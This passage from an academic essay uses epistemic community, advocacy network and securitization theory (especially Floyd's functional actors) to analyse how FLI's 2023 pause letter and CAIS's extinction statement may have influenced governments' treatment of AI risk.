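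The pause letter contains a clear example of accountability politics. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced efforts should perhaps agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) quoted this and replied, "We agree. That point is now." It also noted that the OECD's widely adopted AI principles already require AI systems not to pose unreasonable safety risks. OpenAI continued training models. The letter may have embarrassed the company, but FLI had nothing it could withhold to make OpenAI comply.

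Leverage was therefore mostly moral and came from the signatories. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter at its launch, including Musk, Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then the head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Hall and colleagues observe that celebrities often reach decision makers more easily than NGOs do, because of their popularity rather than their expertise. This may explain Wozniak's value to FLI better than anything in Haas does. The signatories of the extinction statement were useful for a different reason. A politician would find it awkward to call a danger science fiction when the heads of the companies building the technology had just warned of it.

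Information politics is the tactic that fits AI risk organizations least well. Human rights campaigners can use testimony from witnesses and victims, but nobody can give such testimony about human extinction. The pause letter does cite research in its footnotes, and FLI followed it in April with a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*. CAIS could report who was worried. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* describes the CAIS statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed their concerns only in private. This was new and politically useful information, although it was about the people who make AI rather than about AI itself.

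### Doors that were already open

The boomerang fits much less well than the tactics do. It describes groups that need foreign allies to speak for them because they can't reach officials directly, and nobody had shut these organizations out. FLI had testified in the European Parliament a year before the pause letter, and its *Our Work* lists "advice and support" to governments on AI safety summits among its activities.

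Sikkink later restricted the boomerang to one of four situations, which differ in whether activists see institutions at home and abroad as open or closed to them.

| | International institutions closed | International institutions open |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic institutions closed** | Little activism, with small chances of success | Boomerang |
| **Domestic institutions open** | Activists defend what they have won at home against international bodies | Coalitions of insiders and outsiders |

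FLI and CAIS belong in the lower right corner. She expects activists there to work mainly on domestic politics and to use international action as an additional option. Her term "insider-outsider coalition" fits a list on which a congressman and company heads appear beside professors well. She also calls this the least studied of the four situations, so the theory has less to offer on the case that matters here.

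Advocates can have access to a government without influencing it. Sikkink counts unresponsive officials, as well as repression, as a form of blockage, and she stresses that a country can be open on most issues and closed on one. Perhaps American officials would listen to anyone but would not consider slowing down American companies. It would have been a boomerang if American groups had turned to London because Washington had refused them, and the British government had then pressed Washington. But FLI addressed its letter to all laboratories and governments at once, without waiting for any of them to refuse. The part of the letter closest to a boomerang is its fallback proposal for a government moratorium, which would have put pressure on companies and not on a state.

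Another reply is that boomerang campaigns can start with international NGOs. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017), by the political scientist Christopher Pallas, describes campaigns in which these NGOs meet a blockage in international policy and then recruit local activists to help them overcome it. This version drops the assumption that the campaign begins with a powerless local group, which clearly did not happen with AI. However, it still begins with a blockage and needs local activists. FLI and CAIS mostly recruited eminent scientists and executives, who were valuable for their reputations rather than for any local following.

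Pallas also found that these inverse campaigns are presumed to be as legitimate as ordinary ones, although they are less representative of the people they speak for and less accountable to them. This criticism applies to the AI case even if the rest of the model does not. FLI's staff and a few advisers wrote the pause letter on behalf of everyone alive, and no local group had asked them to.

Some scholars would drop the boomerang model altogether. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* proposes the term "transcalar" for advocacy that works across levels such as the city, the nation and the world, whether or not it crosses a border or involves an NGO. The term easily fits FLI and CAIS, but it also fits Mexican beekeepers who take a multinational company to court and Chinese NGOs that work on climate policy with their own government, so it helps little in explaining why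 ministers listened.

### Extinction as a campaign issue

Extinction is the most extreme bodily harm possible, so the issue meets Keck and Sikkink's condition on harm, but its causal chain is a problem. For people to lose control of AI in the way CAIS's researchers fear, a developer would have to build a system far more capable than those of 2023, the system would have to pursue goals nobody intended, and people would have to fail to notice or stop it. Experts dispute every step. It is also much easier to blame a torturer or an infant formula salesman than several companies racing each other, especially when the heads of three of them have signed the warning.

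Later research on public opinion suggests that this is a handicap. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

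Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about existential risk came last. Most groups of respondents ranked them worst or second worst, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The third explanation also casts doubt on CAIS's favorite symbol, the comparison with nuclear weapons. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could show pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to people who remembered the bombing of their own cities, but CAIS has no similar memories to appeal to. The survey measured preferences, not the reasons for them, so all three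 explanations remain plausible guesses.

The ranking is also only relative, so people may still have found the messages about extinction compelling, but less so than others. Each theme had only three messages, and a single unpopular one lowered the average for mental health. The authors work in advocacy and communications and want to mobilize the public, but they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

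The trend in public concern is less clear. The same paper reports that the share of people worried about losing control of AI has held steady at about 60 percent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a five-country survey in which concern fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, conducted that survey. The two figures are unlikely to measure the same thing, and differences in question wording may explain the gap.

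Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. In 2023, FLI and CAIS had good access to elites, and ministers could act on a warning that most voters found remote. The survey is therefore much better evidence that talk of extinction will not build a mass movement than that it failed to persuade governments. FLI later campaigned on broader themes, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were backing its shared declaration, which included accountability for AI companies.

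### An international list or an international network?

Both organizations are American, and the British government responded most visibly in 2023, but people from other countries also took part. FLI published the pause letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, and the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed came from five continents. Researchers at Chinese universities and the head of research at a Russian AI association signed the extinction statement. FLI's conferences had also given researchers the kind of regular contact that Keck and Sikkink expect networks to grow from.

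A signature is not a dense exchange of information, however, and who counts as a member from the target country depends on which country that is. If FLI and CAIS mainly wanted to change American companies and law, they were themselves from the target country, but most of their work was then ordinary domestic lobbying. To change China, they would have needed Chinese members who could press Beijing or ask others to do so. The Chinese signatories made the concern more respectable in China, as Carnegie found, but there is no sign that they asked foreigners to press their government. Their role was closer to the spread of ideas among experts that Haas described than to a campaign.

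Britain is the most promising case for a transnational network, because American organizations had to reach officials who had no obligation to them. Evidence that they worked through British allies who passed on information and pressured their own ministers would support Keck and Sikkink's account far more than a count of the nationalities on either list.

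## The functional actor account: influence on how states treat a threat

In 2023 some political leaders began to repeat warnings about AI. A danger's political standing changes once a prime minister has named it, and the Copenhagen School studies how dangers acquire that standing. The school is named after the city where Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver worked at a peace research institute. They and Jaap de Wilde set out its theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

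### How an issue becomes a matter of security

As the Cold War ended, scholars debated whether security meant only military defense or also covered problems such as poverty and migration. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde asked instead how people come to treat something as a threat to survival, whether or not it really is one. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates this by comparing traffic accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill many more people each year, but governments accept them as a fact of life, while they have suspended civil rights and fought wars over terrorism.

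The theory draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married. Wæver argued that a leader who calls something a security threat is also acting, by claiming a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

A securitizing actor declares that something, called the referent object, faces a threat to its existence. The referent object is often the state, but it can also be an industry, a religious community or the planet's climate, as long as people accept that it has a claim to survive. The declaration is meant to justify emergency measures that break the rules of ordinary politics, but it remains only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it. Under the 1998 book's definition, a fully successful securitization also requires that someone takes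 emergency action and that breaking the rules affects relations with others.

The audience is the least developed of these ideas. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) points out that the original theory gives only vague criteria for telling whether an audience has accepted a claim. There may also be several audiences that disagree. The paper cites Paul Roe's research on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found that Tony Blair went to war with Parliament's formal consent but without the British public's moral support.

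The Copenhagen School generally regards securitization as bad because leaders can use it to escape democratic control. It prefers desecuritization, the return of an issue to normal bargaining. If FLI and CAIS helped securitize AI, most of the School's theorists would not have approved.

### Floyd's reconstruction of the functional actor

The 1998 book gives functional actors very little space. A functional actor "significantly influences decisions in the field of security" without being the referent object or the actor who calls for its protection. The authors promised to cover functional actors in the chapters on five sectors of security, but used the label in only three. Wæver later wrote that functional actors are not involved in securitization at all. Rita Floyd reports in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* that when she asked Buzan about the term in 2018, he said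 it had been "pulled out of the air".

Floyd tested whether the category was worth keeping by examining what each actor in the original examples does. Armies carry out emergency measures, which makes them executors of a securitization. Arms manufacturers and environmental organizations point out threats and ask governments to deal with them, so they are securitization requesters. Polluting industries are threateners because they are the source of the threat. In the economic sector, firms and states either cause the threat or help to counter it. Each of these actors already had another role, so the label "functional actor" added nothing.

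Floyd found one function left over, that of the "veto" actors mentioned in the book, who contest or ignore a securitization. Later scholars had mostly assigned this role to the audience, so she reconsidered who the audience is. In ordinary English, an audience is the people a speaker addresses. Wæver had described a declaration of security as partly a threat and partly a promise. Floyd concluded that its audience is the threateners, whom it warns, and the referent object, which it promises to protect. Both can object on their own behalf, but governments often overrule them. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, many West Africans in the affected areas opposed the emergency measures and some attacked burial workers, but the measures continued.

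Many people also take sides on securitizations in which they are neither threatened nor under suspicion. Germany's foreign minister, for example, criticized Donald Trump's plan for a wall on the Mexican border. Floyd considers these people the real functional actors. They endorse or oppose a securitization on behalf of others while it is under way.

Timing separates functional actors from requesters, who try to get a more powerful actor to start a securitization, and from "pre-emptors", who try to stop one from starting. The same person can request first and endorse later, as Al Gore did on climate change.

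Floyd expected many colleagues to reject her narrow definition of the audience because they value the audience as a democratic check. Her definition of a functional actor raises a problem that matters more for FLI and CAIS. The 1998 definition requires significant influence, whereas hers requires only a public attempt at influence, and she leaves the conditions for success to future research. Showing that CAIS was a functional actor in her sense therefore doesn't show that it influenced anybody.

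### Five roles

Floyd sorts functional actors into five roles by the source of their power. She does not discuss AI, so the last column of the table extends her scheme to AI in 2023.

| Role | Source of power | Example from Floyd's article | Candidates in the AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Control over what the public hears and how | Fox News and The Guardian, on migrants heading for the US border in 2018 | Newspapers that reported the two texts |
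| Legitimater or delegitimater | A recognized right to approve or refuse | Parliaments and foreign leaders | Governments that joined Britain's summit |
| Epistemic community | Expert knowledge | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Hinton, Bengio and CAIS's researchers |
| Rebel | Protest by ordinary people | Britons who marched against Trump's policies | Members of the public who signed the pause letter |
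| Champion | Fame or personal standing | Al Gore | Wozniak and other celebrities |

She defines an epistemic community much more loosely than Haas does. Her definition includes academics, think tanks, NGOs and companies that argue from knowledge, and requires only that others perceive that knowledge as scientific. CAIS, which came fairly close to meeting Haas's definition, easily meets hers.

Perception also matters for legitimaters. Many people think a securitization needs the consent of parliament or of those it affects most, and elected leaders have to take that view seriously whether or not it is correct.

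### From request to endorsement in 2023

FLI and CAIS could not inspect a laboratory, sign a treaty or forbid a company to train a model. Only governments can take emergency measures, so the two organizations depended on governments to do what they asked. The functional actor account starts from this dependence, which is its main advantage over the other two accounts.

The account also makes sense of the mixed results of 2023. A requester can bring a threat to a government's attention, but the government chooses its own words and measures, and may even choose a different thing to protect. Leaders could therefore accept that AI might be extremely dangerous and still ignore the request for a pause. Juha Vuori, whose work Floyd builds on, describes how people outside official authority can use the language of security to get an issue onto decision makers' agenda if they have enough social capital.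 The extinction statement fits this description closely. The signatories supplied the social capital, and CAIS named a threat, ranked it with two dangers that governments already treat as emergencies, and left the response to governments.

FLI was clearly a requester in March 2023, when it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. CAIS was also a requester in Washington and Brussels when it published its statement on 30 May, but in Britain it was arguably endorsing something officials had already begun to say. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, cite a Guardian report of 25 May that the prime minister's office had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, reproduces the official text, which says that Sunak and the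 heads of AI companies had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

This order of events weakens the claim that Sunak first learned of the idea from the extinction statement. He may have learned of it from FLI's letter, the companies or someone else.

Once governments spoke of existential risk, both organizations encouraged them. FLI urged that the British summit become a regular event, and CAIS presented leaders' replies to its statement as a sign of progress. This would make FLI and CAIS functional actors if a securitization was under way for them to endorse. Sunak's speech shortly before the summit gives reason to doubt that one was. Computer Weekly reported that he said the most extreme danger was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", though its consequences would be incredibly serious if it came about. Leaders who want to justify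 emergency measures do not usually reassure people in this way.

Floyd holds that a securitization exists once a securitizing actor has framed an issue as a matter of security, but succeeds only when countermeasures follow. Sunak's speech barely meets the first standard, and meeting the second would require a government to have then taken countermeasures. If no government did, FLI and CAIS were requesters who got only part of what they asked for. "Requester" is therefore the safer label for both in 2023, even though the account is named after functional actors.

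The same caution applies to the celebrities. Gore is a champion because he uses climate science without producing any, and people listen to him because he is famous. Wozniak and Harari were in a similar position when they signed the pause letter. So were the musician Grimes and the podcaster Sam Harris, whom TRPlane's *OpenAI's Altman and other AI giants back warning about extinction risk* lists as signatories of the extinction statement. But champions act during a securitization, and these people were famous requesters on the day they signed. Anyone who signed once and then fell silent never became a champion.

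The account also covers opponents. TRPlane complained of "hysterical headlines" that diverted attention from damage AI was already doing, such as the free use of copyrighted work. An outlet that makes this argument before governments have acted is trying to pre-empt a securitization, and if it continues afterwards, it becomes a gatekeeper who opposes one. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted that Yann LeCun and Meta were missing from the list of signatories. Their absence alone would not count as opposition, because the theory requires a public objection.

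Floyd applies this requirement strictly. An arms industry may affect a government's decisions because it is important for exports, but she calls it a factor, not an actor, unless it speaks up for or against a securitization. By the same test, donors who funded AI risk organizations but made no public appeal of their own were factors. Tallinn and Musk signed the pause letter, so they count as actors. Whether Open Philanthropy and Buterin do depends on what they said in public, regardless of how much they gave.

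The rule is simple, but it can obscure the most important cause. A grant that pays an organization's staff may help its campaign more than the signatures of a dozen famous people. A donor who says nothing in public could still qualify as a functional actor under the 1998 definition, which requires only significant influence on security decisions.

### Speaking for humanity

Floyd's functional actors speak on behalf of others, which is a problem if the referent object is humanity. The staff of FLI and CAIS are part of humanity, as are the scientists and celebrities who signed, so if AI threatened to kill everyone, they would also be speaking for themselves. Floyd accepts that academics who are part of a referent object are members of the audience when they object to its securitization. That exception is minor in most cases, but here it applies to everyone, so no functional actors seem to remain.

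Her article suggests some solutions. Gore campaigned for action on climate change to safeguard future generations, who cannot speak for themselves. Human extinction would also deprive future people of their lives, so FLI and CAIS could count as speaking for them. This argument covers only part of their message, since both also warned of dangers to people alive now.

Relaxing the condition is probably a better solution. By "on behalf of", Floyd means for the sake of other people, and she allows that a functional actor may mainly want to help itself. She also treats parliaments as functional actors, although their members represent the public being protected, and she admits that the border is fluid. If mixed motives are acceptable, someone who fears for his own children and everyone else's can be a functional actor. But almost anyone in the audience could then be one too, which leaves little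 of the distinction that justified the category.

Hobson and Corry raise a more political objection. People have often drawn the boundaries of "humanity" to leave others out, and talk of one humanity under threat conceals how unequally people cause extreme risks and suffer from them. Whoever defines humanity and decides how to protect it also gains power. Hobson and Corry worry that dominant interests could end up "posing as humanity". They were discussing research on existential risk in general, but the worry clearly applies to two unelected American nonprofits.

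The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote a dissertation on macrosecuritization, the attempt to treat something as a threat to a group larger than a state. Its abstract appears in a memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. No world authority can speak or act for humanity's security, so the great powers decide together whether such attempts succeed. Sears compared AI with the international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention. He argued that attempts fail when governments fear their rivals more than the shared danger. A group like CAIS might persuade every great power that AI is dangerous and still fail if each concludes that the greater danger is another country getting it first.

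### Companies on both sides of the warning

If advanced AI could cause extinction, the companies that build it are at the source of the threat, like the polluters in the 1998 book. Floyd does not require threateners to intend harm, and she notes that people cause climate change without intending to. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were therefore possible threateners in 2023, and when their chief executives signed the extinction statement, they became requesters too.

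Her scheme allows one actor to have several roles, so this does not refute it. But a securitizing speech is supposed to warn threateners off, and the extinction statement warns nobody in particular. It names only "AI" as the source of the danger, so companies could sign it without admitting to anything. FLI, by contrast, addressed its pause letter to the laboratories, which made it a direct warning to the possible threateners.

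Critics think the companies' part in the request shaped how governments saw the problem. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (April 2026) argues that talk of extinction drew attention away from proven harms. The companies' signatures are consistent with both that suspicion and sincere concern.

### Were FLI and CAIS securitizing actors themselves?

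Many scholars would treat FLI and CAIS as securitizing actors rather than requesters. The 1998 book gives them good grounds, because it lists lobbyists and pressure groups among the possible securitizing actors, along with political leaders and governments, as Baele and Thomson show in *Securitization Theory*.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) take this view of AI. They studied 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the media, using 30 codes to record themes such as regulation, militarization and adversaries. Most of the technical texts presented humanity as the thing to protect. Government texts varied a good deal. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentioned China 696 times, militarization made up about 11 percent of the codings and regulation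 about 3 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up under 2 percent and regulation about 20 percent.

In their account, scientists and technical experts are the securitizing actors, who use their expertise to engage "functional actors" such as national governments. This almost exactly reverses Floyd's scheme. It is also hard to reconcile with the 1998 definition, since governments usually call for security themselves and take the emergency measures. The authors may simply mean that governments are the ones able to act.

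Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the extinction statement as a macrosecuritization based on threat. They contrast it with texts based on risk, in which the danger is diffuse and the remedy is precaution within ordinary regulation. In their view, CAIS called for urgent action that went beyond conventional risk management. That seems to read too much into one sentence about priorities. In the 1998 theory, a securitizing move combines an existential threat with a demand for exceptional measures. CAIS named the threat but asked for no particular measure. FLI made an exceptional demand, to halt the most advanced research in an industry, but listed the danger to human survival alongside propaganda and lost jobs. The two texts together come closer to a complete securitizing move than either does alone.

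*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) gives the leading role to politicians, who it says construct AI as an existential or systemic threat. Guo and Zhang measured which terms appear near each other in official documents from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. "Safety" was linked to health and the internal market in the European texts, and to robustness and reliability in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was linked most strongly to stability. They conclude that the three are regulating different things under the same word. Because they looked only at official documents, they were unlikely to find a securitizing role for nonprofits. But their result is what one would expect if governments took up a request and adapted it to their own concerns.

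*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, also assigns the securitizing role to political actors, who protect the nation, the regime or a civilization's values. It argues that people who work with a technology every day have concrete impressions of it that compete with talk of existential threats. People resist claims about an abstract danger less because they have no experience to weigh against them, and ministers who want to act may need only that lack of resistance. People can find a message dull without resisting it, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about existential risk were the least compelling.

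The dispute is partly about terminology. Anyone can make a securitizing move, and FLI and CAIS at least attempted one, but only a government can complete it with emergency measures. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in a speech in September 2023, and both descriptions fit. Either CAIS was the securitizing actor and von der Leyen was an audience that accepted its claim, or CAIS was a requester and she made the claim herself. A researcher would need much the same evidence in either case, namely what the Commission had said before the speech and what it did afterwards. AlgorithmWatch provides some evidence of the Commission's earlier statements, finding no mention of societal collapse among the AI risks listed in Commission documents from around 2021.

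Floyd's vocabulary is still more useful for studying influence, because it separates what a group asked for from what a government decided. It also makes it easier to notice when the request changes. In 2023 Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, asked governments to protect humanity from AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he later wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with a defense contract, also advised governments on how to protect themselves from each other. As Leicht describes it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, the proposal was for states to prevent one another from building destabilizing superintelligence through something like the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Leicht also disputes the common view that AI was bound to become a matter of national security.

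## Where the three accounts disagree and what each predicts

Yoshua Bengio advised FLI on the pause letter, signed the extinction statement and explained to US senators how people could lose control of AI. On this record, he could be an expert informing governments, a member of a campaign or someone asking governments to act against a threat. All three descriptions could be true at once, so the accounts compete only where they make claims that cannot all be true.

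### Rivals and roles

Keck and Sikkink sort cross-border networks by their members' main motive, so a researcher who uses their scheme has to decide whether the people around FLI and CAIS were an epistemic community or an advocacy network. The two types differ in degree, because Haas also requires an epistemic community to have principled beliefs, and people who campaign against torture usually have some idea of what causes it. But if the members stopped believing that AI systems could escape human control, Haas would expect an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate, while an advocacy network could look for another argument for the same cause.

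Floyd's scheme is compatible with Haas's, and a group could easily fit both. In *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, an epistemic community is one of five roles that a functional actor can play, and the same people can play more than one. Haas explains why officials listen to experts, and Floyd identifies where those experts enter the process of treating something as a threat.

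Experts and campaigners can also work together for a long time. *The respectable politics of climate change* (Gough and Shackley, 2001) describes an epistemic community on climate change that included environmental and development NGOs. The NGOs developed policy solutions, helped to construct knowledge, and lobbied or campaigned. FLI and CAIS between them did all three in 2023.

The comparison has two limits. Gough and Shackley note that orthodox policy institutions and companies had accepted climate change to an extent unusual for an environmental issue, but the risk of extinction from AI had no such acceptance in 2023. They also let members of the community differ in their core beliefs, their objectives and how they construct the problem, which Haas's definition does not allow. Under this looser definition, almost everyone who signed the extinction statement could count as a member, and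 a researcher could no longer test whether agreement among experts made any difference.

Haas better described such mixtures as an epistemic community and its allies. When ecologists were working to control pollution in the Mediterranean, several groups of natural scientists allied with them but shared only some of their beliefs. Calling these groups allies counts them as part of the coalition without implying that they share all of the ecologists' beliefs.

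### Did influence depend on agreement among experts?

Haas notes that where scientific evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics has tended to decide the issue more than technical merit has. If AI experts were deeply divided in 2023 and governments still adopted one faction's view, then something other than consensual knowledge must have moved them, and his account would fail to explain their decision.

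Keck and Sikkink's account of advocacy networks requires much less agreement than the epistemic community account, since campaigners can share a goal without sharing a theory. Floyd's account of functional actors requires even less, because experts only have to appear scientific to other people.

The best evidence on this point is probably what officials repeated. A government paper that explained step by step how an AI system might escape control, and then proposed measures to interrupt those steps, would favor Haas's account. A speech that compared AI with nuclear war and mentioned famous signatories, but gave no reasons, would favor Keck and Sikkink's. If officials cited scientists' prizes but ignored well-known disagreements among those scientists, that would fit Floyd's looser notion of expertise.

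Haas recommends identifying influential experts by looking for names that recur on lists of delegates to intergovernmental meetings, and for people who draft background reports or brief diplomats. Researchers can then learn what these experts believed from their early publications, speeches and testimony. He also cites Diana Crane's finding that political influence came from expert committees that might or might not belong to an international scientific association. By analogy, a few scientists whom ministers consulted could have been influential in 2023 even if CAIS itself had little influence.

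A government's refusal to follow experts is harder to interpret. Haas cites studies of countries that responded differently to the same evidence about pesticides, so a government that ignored AI experts would not show that the experts disagreed. He proposes comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and looking at policy before, during and after its activity. This is difficult for AI because ChatGPT and the news coverage of the two texts reached most governments at about the same time. A researcher would have to compare countries where experts had regular access to ministers with countries where officials mainly read about them.

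### Principle or material interest

Haas, like Keck and Sikkink, expects members to act at least partly on principle. Floyd accepts that a functional actor may act mainly for its own benefit, and warns that the defense industry may lobby experts to pass off vested interests as objective knowledge. If researchers found that AI companies had shaped the warnings of 2023 to protect their profits, that would seriously weaken the epistemic community and advocacy network accounts but hardly affect Floyd's.

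Advice that goes against the adviser's own wishes is especially useful evidence. Haas mentions C. Everett Koop, a US surgeon general who opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds, and a Catholic priest trained in carbon dating who offered evidence against the claim that the Turin shroud was Christ's. In both cases professional standards prevailed over personal belief. An AI equivalent would be a researcher devoted to preventing extinction who published a result showing that one of the feared dangers was smaller than people thought.

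Someone who gives up a well-paid job to warn about AI is probably not doing it for money, but the sacrifice does little to distinguish experts from campaigners, because both make such sacrifices.

Researchers may learn more from people who change jobs. Haas asks whether officials in cross-border alliances get their interests from their posts or already had them, in which case they will probably keep pursuing them after they leave. A researcher could ask the same about people who move between nonprofits, AI companies and ministries. If someone argued for compulsory testing at a nonprofit and still did so at a company, belief is the more likely explanation. If their view changed when they changed employer, material interest becomes more plausible, although people also learn things in new jobs. A match between someone's job and their opinion is weak evidence that the job shaped the opinion,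 because employers tend to hire people who already agree with them.

Haas writes that the ties and informal networks among members of an epistemic community give them moral support for unpopular beliefs, but also inhibit them from recanting. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation that members would withdraw if anomalies undermined those beliefs, because the solidarity that makes a community effective may also stop them from admitting a mistake.

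A community's core can be sincere even when its allies have material interests. *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992), the conclusion of Haas's special issue, returns to the Mediterranean case, where ecologists had drawn up an agenda so rich that other groups could benefit from supporting the program. The important question is whether the allies changed what the core was asking for. Comparing successive drafts of an open letter, or an organization's policy proposals before and after a large grant, could show this.

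### Persuaded, pressed or already moving

Haas expects uncertain officials to seek advice, whereas in Keck and Sikkink's cases campaigners seek out officials or people who can influence them. It therefore matters who contacted whom. If an uncertain ministry invited experts in and its internal papers then changed, the experts probably persuaded it. Ministers who yield to pressure tend to do so late and reluctantly, once newspapers, allies or voters have made the old position politically damaging, and their private papers may show that they never accepted the argument.

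The functional actor account also allows that governments were already coming to treat AI as a threat and outside groups endorsed a decision in progress. Drafts, budgets and minutes dated before the pause letter would support this explanation if they discussed a threat to human survival. Documents that discussed only ordinary AI regulation would not, because a government can plan rules on privacy or discrimination without considering extinction.

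Such evidence would count, on all three accounts, against the claim that FLI and CAIS had influence. It would weaken Floyd's scheme the least, because that scheme also covers groups that only applauded a decision.

The account that fits best may differ from one decision to the next. A government might have already planned an AI law, accepted scientists' advice that the law cover loss of control, and published its safety tests only after campaigners embarrassed it. For each decision, Haas would have a researcher identify credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out, and then consider other explanations. For example, if an early agenda for Britain's summit had covered only jobs and disinformation, the researcher would have to explain how loss of control got onto it.

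Experts may also succeed on details but fail on the main question. In the special issue, John Ikenberry studied the postwar economic settlement that Britain and the United States negotiated during the Second World War. According to Haas's summary, experts could agree only in areas removed from the "political whirl". In 2023, methods for testing AI models were arguably such an area, but whether to halt the main project of several large companies clearly was not.

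### Influence that outlasts the alarm

Only Haas discusses at any length how long influence lasts, but the other two accounts also imply an answer.

Organizations seldom reconsider past choices unless a crisis forces them to. Haas gives the example of Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied its existing safety regulations for tankers to offshore rigs. People who write the first rules on a subject can therefore influence policy long after officials have stopped thinking about the subject. Haas concludes that a group, once in place, will persist until later crises challenge its ability to provide advice. He expects a transnational community's influence to last longer than a national one's because its ideas are in use in more places.

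Adler and Haas likewise argue that influence persists mainly through the institutions a community helps to create and inform. They add that international cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices such communities promote. Haas, however, writes in his own essay that established cooperation can continue even when the distribution of power no longer compels it. Both statements can be true if institutions run on habit until someone resists them and then need a government's backing. An AI company might well resist if a regulator delayed a valuable product.

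A crisis would probably strengthen AI risk experts if it were the kind of disaster they had predicted. They would lose standing if a serious accident happened in a way they had told officials not to worry about, or if officials facing a new shock found their advice useless. A long period without a catastrophe is not a crisis, so by this reasoning the institutions would carry on.

Haas also reviews less encouraging research, including earlier studies which found that scientists' influence on American policy and regulation was at best slight and temporary. Other research found that alliances between officials of different governments weakened as an issue became more prominent and turned into high politics. CAIS asked leaders to rank AI with nuclear war, one of the most prominent issues there is. If leaders took the comparison seriously, they may have moved AI policy away from the specialists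 who had the most influence on it.

Experts can still have influence when a policy ends. Efforts to coordinate international commodity policy collapsed because new knowledge from experts suggested that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

### Five stages of network influence

Keck and Sikkink distinguish five stages in a network's influence:

1. The network creates an issue and gets it onto the agenda.
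2. States and international organizations change what they say about it.
3. Institutions change their procedures, for example by consulting advocates regularly.
4. Governments, international organizations or companies change their policies.
5. States change what they do.

For AI, a government might first discuss extinction at a summit and sign a declaration about it, then set up regular meetings with safety researchers, and later pass a law on testing. It would reach the last stage, a change in behavior, only if its inspectors tested models and acted on the results. Keck and Sikkink separate policy from behavior because a government can have a good law and ignore it.

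The early stages help with the later ones. A government is more vulnerable to criticism once it has promised to protect people from dangerous AI, just as the Soviet Union was after it promised to respect human rights in the Helsinki Accords. Winning such a promise can also split a network, since some members will want to work with the government while others think it has conceded too little.

Influence over what governments say is therefore fragile and must be constantly maintained. A summit declaration has little effect if nobody compares it with what governments do afterwards, and shaming only works on a government that still cares about its reputation for keeping promises. The worst sign for a network would be a government that breaks a promise without political consequences. A change of government is a hard test of the network's influence, because new leaders can say that their predecessors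 made the promise.

Public disappointment is a poor measure of decline. Sikkink's chapter *The Information Paradox* appears in a collection on transnational advocacy published by Dejusticia, a Colombian research and advocacy organization. According to the chapter's subtitle, effective issue creation and information politics can lead people to perceive advocacy as ineffective. This might happen with AI if a network persuades governments to collect reports of accidents. The number of known accidents would rise, and critics might conclude that the campaign for safety had failed. Anyone measuring decline should therefore check whether an increase in reports reflects worse conduct or better monitoring.

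### When a government drops the threat

In the functional actor account, FLI and CAIS could ask governments to treat AI as a threat to humanity, but how long their influence lasts depends mainly on those governments. A government that has securitized AI may later return it to ordinary politics (desecuritization) or start protecting something other than humanity from it.

How easily it can do either depends on what it did in the first place. Floyd argues that if successful securitization involves changing policy as well as language, words alone cannot undo it. Only actors with enough power to undo what Juha Vuori calls the "institutional facts" can desecuritize an issue, and everyone else can only ask them to. A government that has only made speeches about extinction can drop the matter by saying nothing more, but one that has passed laws, hired inspectors and signed treaties has much more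 to dismantle.

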